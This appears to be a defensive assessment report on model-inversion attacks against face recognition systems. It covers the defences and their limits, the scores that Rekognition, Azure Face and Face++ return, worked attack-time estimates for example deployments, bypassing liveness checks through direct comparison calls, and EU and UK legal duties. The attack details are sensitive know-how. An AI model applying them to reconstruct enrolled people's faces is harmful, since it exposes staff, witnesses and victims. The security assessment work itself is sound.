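The loss of robustness from these defences may also matter less in practice than those numbers suggest, because an ordinary classifier hardly has this kind of robustness to begin with. The alterations in the formula are all smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file, which has 256 levels per colour. With changes of about eight steps, the undefended classifiers got every altered photo wrong.

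The best evidence that faint patterns cause the protection comes from an experiment that deliberately encouraged them. During training, Torp and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photo of one person until the network classified it as someone else, then rewarded the network for giving the wrong name. They trained ten networks, half with this extra step and half without. The extra step lowered attack accuracy from 84% to 6.5%. In the later study, a model trained this way still recognised 94.1% of normal photos, and the adapted attacks did no better than the standard one, at 5.8%. However, the model's accuracy fell to 11.9% on photos altered by less than a hundredth of a brightness step.

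Torp and colleagues presented this training as a defence that beat seven others. Smith and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, describe it as a research tool that isn't practical to use. Their changes to the attack were general, so an attack designed for this kind of model might recover more.

Adversarial training makes a classifier's scores reveal more, because the classifier relies more on visible features. A FaceScrub classifier with moderate adversarial training recognised 92.8% of photos. The adapted attack reached 84.2% accuracy when measured with an ordinary classifier and 97.0% when measured with an adversarially trained one. An operator that hardens its classifier against manipulated images should therefore test again for leakage.

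### Differential privacy and people with many photos

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let D and D′ be two sets of training photos that differ in a single photo. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

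A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one photo changes the chance of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11, apart from the small allowance δ. Developers usually provide this protection by limiting each photo's influence on every training step and adding random noise.

The guarantee weakens quickly for someone who supplied many photos. For k photos, the factor grows from e^ε to e^(kε), and the allowance grows too. The people in the CelebA tests had about 30 photos each. For 30 photos, the factor is about ten trillion when ε = 1, which is no protection, and about 20 when ε = 0.1. *GAMIN* (2019) similarly compares preventing inversion to hiding the membership of a whole class, and notes that this requires privacy for groups of records.

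A developer could demand a strong guarantee for all of Ana's photos together, but the classifier would then have to behave almost as if it had never seen her, so it couldn't recognise her reliably. Suppose that a model trained without any of her photos would correctly name a new picture of her once in 1,000 times. Under the guarantee, and ignoring δ, a model trained with them can name her correctly at most e^ε times in 1,000. For the model to recognise her 95% of the time, e^ε must be at least 950, so ε must be at least about 6.9. The same limit applies if the operator has only one photo of each person.

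In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested differential privacy against the GMI attack. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because they found it hard to train a useful face recognition model with differential privacy. The attack still exposed private information at ε = 0.1, and sometimes worked better there than at the weaker setting of ε = 1. Their explanation is that a model prevented from learning the details of single examples may learn the general features of a class more clearly, and inversion recovers those general features. *GAMIN* also reports successful inversion of digit classifiers trained with differential privacy.

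Digits are an imperfect substitute for faces, since no single person's appearance defines the class "3". *Robust Privacy* (2026) tests BREP-MI inversion on a CelebA face classifier and reports a 73% success rate without a defence. It argues that differentially private training reduces memorisation, whereas inversion exploits how a finished model responds to small changes in its input. Its own defence instead makes the model give the same answer for nearly identical images. A survey, *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), concludes that differential privacy may not stop this kind of inversion without making the model substantially less useful. For faces, the case against differential privacy rests mainly on the argument about groups of photos and the difficulty of training a usable model, rather than on measured reconstructions.

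### Changing the extractor in a gallery system

None of these defences hides Ana's template if she is enrolled in a gallery whose extractor never trained on her photos. But the developer can change how the extractor arranges faces. In 2026, Kim and colleagues tested two such changes against their 100-query attack, at a false match rate of one in a million. They counted a reconstruction as successful if the attacked system accepted it. Their results therefore don't depend on a second classifier, but they measure whether a reconstruction can impersonate the enrolled person, not how closely it resembles them.

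One change was to train the extractor to spread its templates evenly, so that 100 scores capture less of each template. The attack succeeded 41.3% of the time against this extractor, compared with 89.3% against TopoFR and 84.9% against SphereFace-R, which use the same type of network. The unmeasured part of a template had an average length of 0.83 in this extractor, 0.73 in TopoFR and 0.69 in SphereFace-R. By Pythagoras' theorem, the measured parts were about 0.56, 0.68 and 0.73 long, respectively. A length of 0.56 is still slightly above the thresholds of 0.52 to 0.55 that Kim and colleagues estimated for ordinary extractors, which helps explain why so many attempts succeeded.

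Spreading the templates further has limited value. Even if templates of 512 numbers were spread perfectly evenly, the roughly 155 accurate scores calculated earlier would be enough to reach a cosine of 0.55. The number of scores required is roughly d × τ², where d is the number of entries in the template and τ is the threshold. Doubling the template to 1,024 numbers would raise the requirement to about 310 scores, but in 2025 Kim and colleagues warned that longer templates require more resources to train, compute and store.

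Raising the threshold increases the number of queries an attacker needs faster, but existing extractors then reject many genuine users. With the threshold set for a false match rate of one in a million, the four open extractors in the 2026 study accepted 94–97% of genuine pairs from LFW. They accepted only 53–60% of genuine pairs with one frontal and one profile view, and 32–59% of those with a large age difference.

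The 2025 team trained a prototype from scratch to work with a stricter threshold, which reduced their attack's success by more than 80%. When Kim and colleagues tested this approach in 2026, their newer attack succeeded only 0.13% of the time. They describe the approach as a way to make an extractor's feature space differ from those of public models, so that an attacker using a downloaded substitute misinterprets the scores.

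This result may not hold against an attacker with a closer substitute. The mismatch depends on both the operator's extractor and the attacker's, and Kim and colleagues used the same public ArcFace model as the substitute throughout. An attacker who learned the training method could train a similar extractor on public photos, and one who obtained the operator's own extractor would face no mismatch. On an ordinary extractor, the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time when the attacker had the exact model. Kim and colleagues leave the effect of closer substitutes to future work.

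Some of the protection could remain even then. If the prototype lets an operator use a higher threshold without rejecting more staff, the attacker needs more scores however good the substitute is. At a threshold of 0.7, for example, the attacker would need about 250 scores if the templates were evenly spread and had 512 numbers each. The 0.13% figure doesn't separate this effect from that of the mismatch.

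The threshold used in the tests may also be too high. On the open extractors, each tenfold reduction in the FMR raised the estimated threshold by 0.05 to 0.08, except the last, from one in 100,000 to one in a million, which raised it by 0.16 to 0.23. Only about eight of the 8.4 million pairs in each draw determine that last value, so a few photos of the same person filed under different names could have raised it. If the correct threshold is lower, both defences would stop fewer attacks than reported. At the threshold for an FMR of one in 100,000, the attack passed 99.6% of the time on ViT-KPRPE and every time on TopoFR.

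Before relying on an unusual feature space, an operator should have testers train a substitute extractor with the same method but different photos, and use it to attack the system. The testers should then repeat the attack with the operator's own extractor. If the attack rarely succeeds in either test, the protection doesn't depend on keeping the model secret. The testers also need to measure how often the system accepts genuine users, because an extractor that rejects everyone would stop every attack.

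## Judging a deployed system and its legal duties

Each published attack needs a certain kind of response from the system and a certain number of queries. An assessor can rule out many attacks by establishing five facts about a system. The order matters because an early fact can make later ones irrelevant.

### The order of assessment

The assessor should first establish the system's design, because it determines what could leak. A classifier's weights retain some information from the staff photos used to train it, while a gallery stores templates. The assessor should also find out where the model runs. If a vendor installs a classifier on customers' phones or cameras, anyone who can extract it has full model access. Rounding scores and limiting queries then offer no protection, so the assessor can go straight to the question of harm.

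Next, the assessor should trace each answer from the model to the last person who sees it. For example, a cloud service may reply to the operator's server, which tells a door controller whether to open the door. The visitor may see only a green light, while the server's log keeps the score to many decimal places. At each point, the assessor should note whether the answer includes a score, whether it covers one person or the whole gallery, and whether it includes scores below the threshold.

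An assessor also needs to know who can send queries and how often. A limit on requests per second protects the server from overload, but the attacks depend on getting a certain number of answers about one person. The assessor should therefore ask for the total number of comparisons anyone can make against one enrolled person in a day, across all doors, apps and accounts.

It also matters whether people can submit image files or have to stand in front of a camera. A camera adds glare, blur and a slightly different angle each time, so a search that changes one pixel by a tiny amount won't work. The equation method tolerates small errors in the scores, but Kim and colleagues didn't test it through a camera.

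The operator has to decide whether it is concerned about exposure of enrolled faces or impersonation, because each requires a different test. The test for exposure is whether people think a reconstruction looks like the enrolled person. The test for impersonation is whether the system itself accepts the image, with its camera and other checks in place. Some systems face only one of these harms. An app that sorts family photos doesn't control access to anything, so exposure is the only concern. If a firm already publishes portraits of its staff, impersonation is the main concern.

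### What three commercial services return

Amazon Rekognition, Microsoft's Face service and Face++, which belongs to the company Megvii, all return scores by default.

| Service | Comparing two faces | Searching a gallery | Thresholds the vendor suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | similarity from 0 to 100, by default only if it is at least 80 | up to 4,096 matches with similarity scores, by default only those of at least 80 | 80 for photo collections, 95 for identity checks, 99 where accuracy is important |
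| Microsoft Face | yes or no, plus a confidence from 0 to 1 | up to 100 candidates above the threshold, each with a confidence | 0.5 by default, higher for uses such as banking |
| Face++ | confidence from 0 to 100, plus reference thresholds | ranked list with confidence scores and reference thresholds | two faces: 70–80 for staff access, 80 or more for high security; gallery: 0.7–0.9, or at least 0.85 for high security |

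A score of 80 is thus Face++'s setting for border control and Amazon's for holiday photos, so an assessor can't compare numbers across vendors.

Amazon's default search threshold gives some protection against reconstruction. AWS lets the caller set the threshold anywhere from 0 to 100, but at the default of 80, a search for a stranger's face will usually return an empty list, without the scores that the equation method needs. At a threshold of 0, one search could return scores for everyone in a small gallery. An operator should therefore fix the threshold and the number of results on its own server, where an app or door controller can't change them. AWS's *CompareFaces* describes the same default for comparisons of two faces. Faces below the threshold appear in a separate list without similarity scores.

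The scores are very precise. AWS gives a sample reply with a similarity of 97.94659423828125, far more detail than is needed to decide whether to open a door.

According to AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, a service description from October 2024, Rekognition never returns face vectors, Amazon's name for templates. This rules out attacks that need the service's template of a submitted photo. Amazon also doesn't share one customer's inputs or outputs with another, so an outsider can reach an operator's gallery only through the operator's application or with the operator's credentials. The researchers behind the 2026 attack on Rekognition used their own account, so their attack doesn't show that a stranger could get the scores.

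The same description gives 95 as an example threshold for identity checks. At that setting, the testing laboratory iBeta measured a false match rate (FMR) of at most 0.00012%, or about one in 830,000, in each of six demographic groups, using sharp, well-lit photos. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* recommends 99 where highly accurate matches are important, such as when a face check is added to an employee badge. Both settings reject nearly all ordinary strangers, but the 2026 attack usually succeeded even at 99.

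Microsoft's *Face Recognition Operations* explains that the company's identification search leaves out candidates below the threshold and returns at most 10 people unless the caller asks for more. It also explains that verification, which compares two faces, returns both a yes-or-no answer and the confidence value behind it, so that customers can apply their own threshold. An operator that means to reveal only the yes-or-no answer should check that its software discards the confidence value.

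In Microsoft's *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy*, the company lists theoretical false match rates for an older recognition model. They follow a simple rule:

FMR = 10^(−10t)

where t is the threshold. The default of 0.5 corresponds to one in 100,000, and 0.6 to one in a million. In a search of 10,000 people, a stranger's chance of matching somebody is therefore nearly 10% at 0.5, but only about 0.1% at 0.7.

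Microsoft offers Azure Face only to customers and partners that it manages, and they have to apply for access, according to its *What is the Azure Face service?*. This makes the service harder for a stranger to study, because an attacker needs an account to collect scores between pairs of their own images. Such scores helped the 2026 attack on Amazon. Restricted access doesn't prevent anyone from sending queries through an approved customer's app.

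Face++ is easier to try because its programming interfaces are free to start with. Face++'s *Face Comparing (1:1)* describes the score as the probability that two faces belong to the same person. But in a separate article, the company advises customers to treat the score as a measure specific to one model and warns that thresholds don't carry over between its products. According to Face++'s *Face Search (1:N)*, customers can't download or display stored face images.

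Face++ also offers software that runs on phones, embedded devices or the customer's own servers. Anyone who has a phone with the software on it has a copy, and if they can get the feature extractor out of that copy, they no longer need a substitute for it.

### A classifier for 40 employees

Suppose a firm has trained a classifier with one hidden layer on photos of its 40 employees. A tablet at reception sends an image file to the firm's server, which returns a probability for each employee. The server can answer ten requests a second and has no other limit on requests.

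The 2015 pixel search would need about 64 million calls to reconstruct one face from a model like this:

64,000,000 calls ÷ 10 per second = 6,400,000 seconds ≈ 74 days

Only the slowest attack takes 74 days per face, or eight years for all 40, so the firm can't conclude from those figures that nobody would bother. SMILE, which starts from a rough copy of the classifier, needs 3,500 queries, or about six minutes at the same speed. Its success rate on the firm's 40-person classifier is unknown, because researchers tested it on classifiers with thousands of people. If the firm had used softmax regression, an attacker could collect enough answers in 69 minutes to copy the model and reconstruct everyone.

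The firm can easily lower the limit to 400 queries a day. Forty people passing reception five times a day generate 200 queries, so this leaves room for failed attempts, and it lengthens a SMILE attack from six minutes to nine days. That is still too short to rely on, so the firm should also make the system return only a name or "not recognised", which is all the receptionist needs, instead of 40 probabilities. An attack that uses only names, such as BREP-MI, takes about 60,000 queries per person, or 150 days at the new limit, and 400 queries would appear in the log every day in an office that normally makes 200.

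The firm should also find out whether the model file is on the tablet, in backups or on a contractor's laptop, and protect each copy as carefully as it would protect the photos.

### A door with five attempts a day

A second firm uses a gallery system. Ana holds her badge to a reader and looks into a camera, and the system compares her face with her stored template. It allows five attempts per badge per day.

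If the door's display shows the similarity score, an attacker who can submit prepared images under Ana's badge number would need

100 scores ÷ 5 per day = 20 days

An attacker would need only ten days to collect the 50 or so scores at which the attack on Amazon began to work. To keep an attacker below 50 scores a year, the firm would have to allow less than one attempt a week, which is too few for Ana to get to work. An attempt limit loose enough for normal use therefore can't prevent the attack if the score is visible.

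If the door answers only yes or no, the attack by Rahimi and colleagues would need 10,360 attempts at an FMR of 1%:

10,360 attempts ÷ 5 per day = 2,072 days ≈ 5.7 years

At a stricter FMR of one in 10,000, the same method takes 20,260 attempts, or about 11 years. The attacker must also be able to submit templates directly, which the camera doesn't allow. Removing the score from the display turns a three-week attack into one that takes years, and Ana loses very little because she only wants the door to open.

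Both calculations assume that the firm counts attempts across the whole building. If the building has ten doors and the firm counts attempts at each one separately, collecting the 100 scores takes two days.

Logged scores deserve as much attention as displayed ones. Suppose the firm stops using badges and has the camera compare each arriving face with the templates of all 200 employees. If the software logs every comparison, one morning's arrivals produce 199 scores between Ana's template and her colleagues' faces, with no suspicious queries. Those faces are less informative than images chosen for an attack, but the scores could still reveal part of her template.

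This is another reason to prefer verification, which Microsoft recommends for secure building access because searching a whole gallery is technically harder. For audits, Face++ suggests recording the model version, threshold, image quality, result of any check for a live person, and final decision. Such a log is enough to explain most decisions without storing a score.

### When a reconstruction adds something

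If Ana's portrait is on her employer's website, a reconstruction of her face reveals nothing new. An attacker can also start with the portrait to impersonate her, so the reconstruction adds little unless the portrait is old or unusual. An image built from scores is made to match her enrolled template, so it may pass a strict threshold that a portrait from ten years ago fails.

Anyone who can search a gallery with a public photo of a politician can learn from a single match that the politician is enrolled, without reconstructing a face. If the gallery is a list of suspects or banned customers, revealing that may do more harm than reconstructing a face that everyone already knows.

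Reconstruction matters most when the identities of the people in the gallery are secret. A police list of wanted persons may contain suspects who don't know they are being sought. A list of protected witnesses or undercover officers contains people who could be in danger if anyone connected their faces with their roles. AWS describes a customer, Marinus Analytics, whose software helps agencies find victims of human trafficking. A rough likeness from a gallery of victims could be dangerous if seen by someone who already knows the victim. It would be less useful to a stranger, because commercial services rarely matched reconstructions to the right person in Wenger and colleagues' 2022 tests.

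Most galleries include both people whose photos are already public and people whose photos are not. In an office of 200 people, 190 may have a public photo while a few have kept theirs offline, perhaps because of a violent former partner. The assessor should consider those few separately, because an average over the whole staff would hide the effect on them.

### What liveness checks stop

A liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. In Amazon's version, the user moves their face into an oval on the screen and holds still while the screen shows a series of coloured lights. The software looks for signs of a fake in the video and returns a score from 0 to 100. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness* distinguishes presentation attacks, in which someone holds a photo, screen or mask up to the camera, from injection attacks, in which someone bypasses the camera and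 feeds in a prepared video.

There is good evidence on presentation attacks. iBeta (2023) made 750 attempts on an Android phone with five types of fake, including silicone, latex and 3D-printed masks, and none passed at a threshold of 50. AWS reports that another 900 attempts with simpler fakes, such as printed photos and phone screens, also failed, and that all 550 attempts by genuine users in the two tests succeeded. With no successes in 750 independent attempts, the true success rate is probably below 0.4%, or below about 2% for any one type of fake, which had 150 attempts. No attack passed Microsoft's liveness check at the same two levels of testing, according to Microsoft.

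The simpler test covered fakes like a reconstructed face printed on paper or shown on a phone screen, so a good liveness check should stop most impersonation images at a door. The iBeta tests provide little evidence about injected video. AWS suggests raising the threshold to 80 or 90 to counter sophisticated injection attacks, but this rejects more genuine users. AWS's *Face Liveness Shared Responsibility Model* also makes customers responsible for securing the device that sends the video, and recommends further checks such as one-time codes.

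Liveness checks do less to prevent someone from collecting scores. Amazon's check returns a frame from the video, which the operator then submits for comparison in a separate request, so anyone who can call the comparison directly can skip the check. To close this gap, the operator should let only its own server request comparisons, and only for frames from a check that has just succeeded. Even then, the check doesn't protect scores in a log or undo the harm if someone already has a likeness of a protected witness.

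### Whether anyone has done this outside a laboratory

The attacks in the preceding sections are all experiments by researchers. In *Algorithms that remember*, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) wrote that they knew of no documented attack "in the wild" that recovered a model's training data or revealed whose data it contained, and that it was unclear how well such attacks would work in practice. In 2025, Biometric Update still described template inversion as "mostly theoretical, at least so far".

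Both are passing remarks, not based on a systematic search for incidents. A victim might also never find out, since 100 ordinary-looking queries leave little trace and the reconstruction happens on the attacker's computer. The lack of known cases suggests that most criminals have easier ways to get a picture of someone. It's weaker evidence when it comes to secret galleries, where those easier ways don't exist.

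### Whether the model itself is personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. This includes staff photos and stored templates. Templates that an operator uses to identify people fall into a special category of data with stricter conditions. Microsoft tells customers that they are responsible for informing people, obtaining their consent and deleting the data as the law requires.

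A trained model is a harder case, because companies have usually regarded models as intellectual property. Veale and colleagues argue, by analogy with pseudonymised data, that a model open to inversion may be personal data as well. If a hospital replaces patients' names with numbers and keeps the key elsewhere, the numbered records are still personal data, because the key can link them back to the patients. In the analogy, the model corresponds to the numbered records, and the attacker's other information about the same people corresponds to the key. Someone who has both can recover part of the training data. For a staff classifier, the key could simply be a list matching each output to an employee.

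The analogy is strongest when one organisation holds both the model and the key, though Veale and colleagues also see legal support for it when different organisations hold them. The analogy also depends on the attack working. For faces, they cite the 95% recognition rate from the 2015 experiment, which applied only to the most accurate workers and the simplest classifier. An operator could therefore accept the legal argument and still dispute that its own model can be inverted.

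If the argument succeeds, deleting the staff photos after training doesn't end the operator's duties. The operator still needs a lawful basis and a time limit for keeping the model, and could have to report the theft of the model file as a data breach. Ana could ask for her data to be erased when she leaves. The operator of a gallery system can quickly delete her template, but removing her name from a classifier's list leaves the effect of her photos in the weights, so the operator would probably have to retrain the classifier without them.

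The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that the authorities should decide case by case (EDPB, 2024). A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The authorities have to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

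These two conditions roughly match full model access and query-only access, so an operator can't meet them merely by keeping its model on a server. The first also covers "probabilistic" extraction, which suggests that a reconstruction needn't be exact to count. A softmax regression model would be unlikely to meet the conditions if an attacker could reconstruct 40 faces from it with an hour of queries. For a deep classifier, the outcome could depend on which measure of success the authority accepts, because a second classifier and a human judge can disagree widely.

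This test may not apply to a staff classifier. *Development and deployment of AI models in a GDPR compliant way* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) explains that this part of the Opinion covers models that are not designed to provide personal data related to their training data. A staff classifier is designed to name the people in its training photos, so an authority might well decide that it falls outside that group. For a gallery system, the test mainly concerns the extractor and the strangers whose photos the developer used to train it, because the staff templates are personal data in any case.

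Kim, Paik and colleagues suggested in 2025 that withholding scores might conflict with the GDPR's rules on explaining automated decisions. Veale and colleagues summarise those rules as allowing a person affected by a significant and fully automated decision to ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it, or for a human to reconsider it. If the door rejects Ana, the firm can explain that her face didn't match closely enough, that the image was too dark and that a guard will check her badge. This probably satisfies the rules without sending a precise score to everyone who submits a picture.

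### Security rules and the irreversibility standard

In its guidance on AI security, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats model inversion as a risk that organisations have to assess. It asks model suppliers to consider whether their models contain personal data or could reveal it under attack. For models that people query over a network, it suggests monitoring for suspicious use and limiting the number of queries. An organisation that hands over the whole model can no longer monitor for attacks, but the ICO still holds it responsible for assessing and reducing the risk to people in the training data. The ICO placed this guidance under review after a new data law in June 2025, so operators should check for a later version.

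Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must, where appropriate, address confidentiality attacks, which include model inversion. But the article sets no maximum accuracy for an attack and no minimum number of queries that an attack must need, so it doesn't settle whether a particular design is secure enough.

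Only some face recognition systems are high-risk under the Act. The high-risk list includes remote biometric identification, such as a camera that compares passers-by with a watchlist. It excludes systems whose only purpose is to verify that someone is who they claim to be, so the badge-and-camera door is probably excluded.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 was to apply to the listed systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An operator should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies.

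ISO/IEC 24745, an international standard on protecting biometric information, deals more directly with reconstruction. It requires irreversibility, meaning that nobody should be able to use a stored record to recover the face or features it was made from. Recovering a likeness would violate this requirement, even if the original photo can't be recovered. Ordinary templates don't meet it, since published networks can turn them into faces that recognition systems accept. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes it binding.

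Vendors try to make templates irreversible by transforming or encrypting them. A protected template can still leak through the system's answers, as Bassit and colleagues showed with encrypted templates. A buyer should therefore ask whether the attacker in the vendor's irreversibility tests had only the stolen template or also received scores or yes-or-no decisions, and how many.
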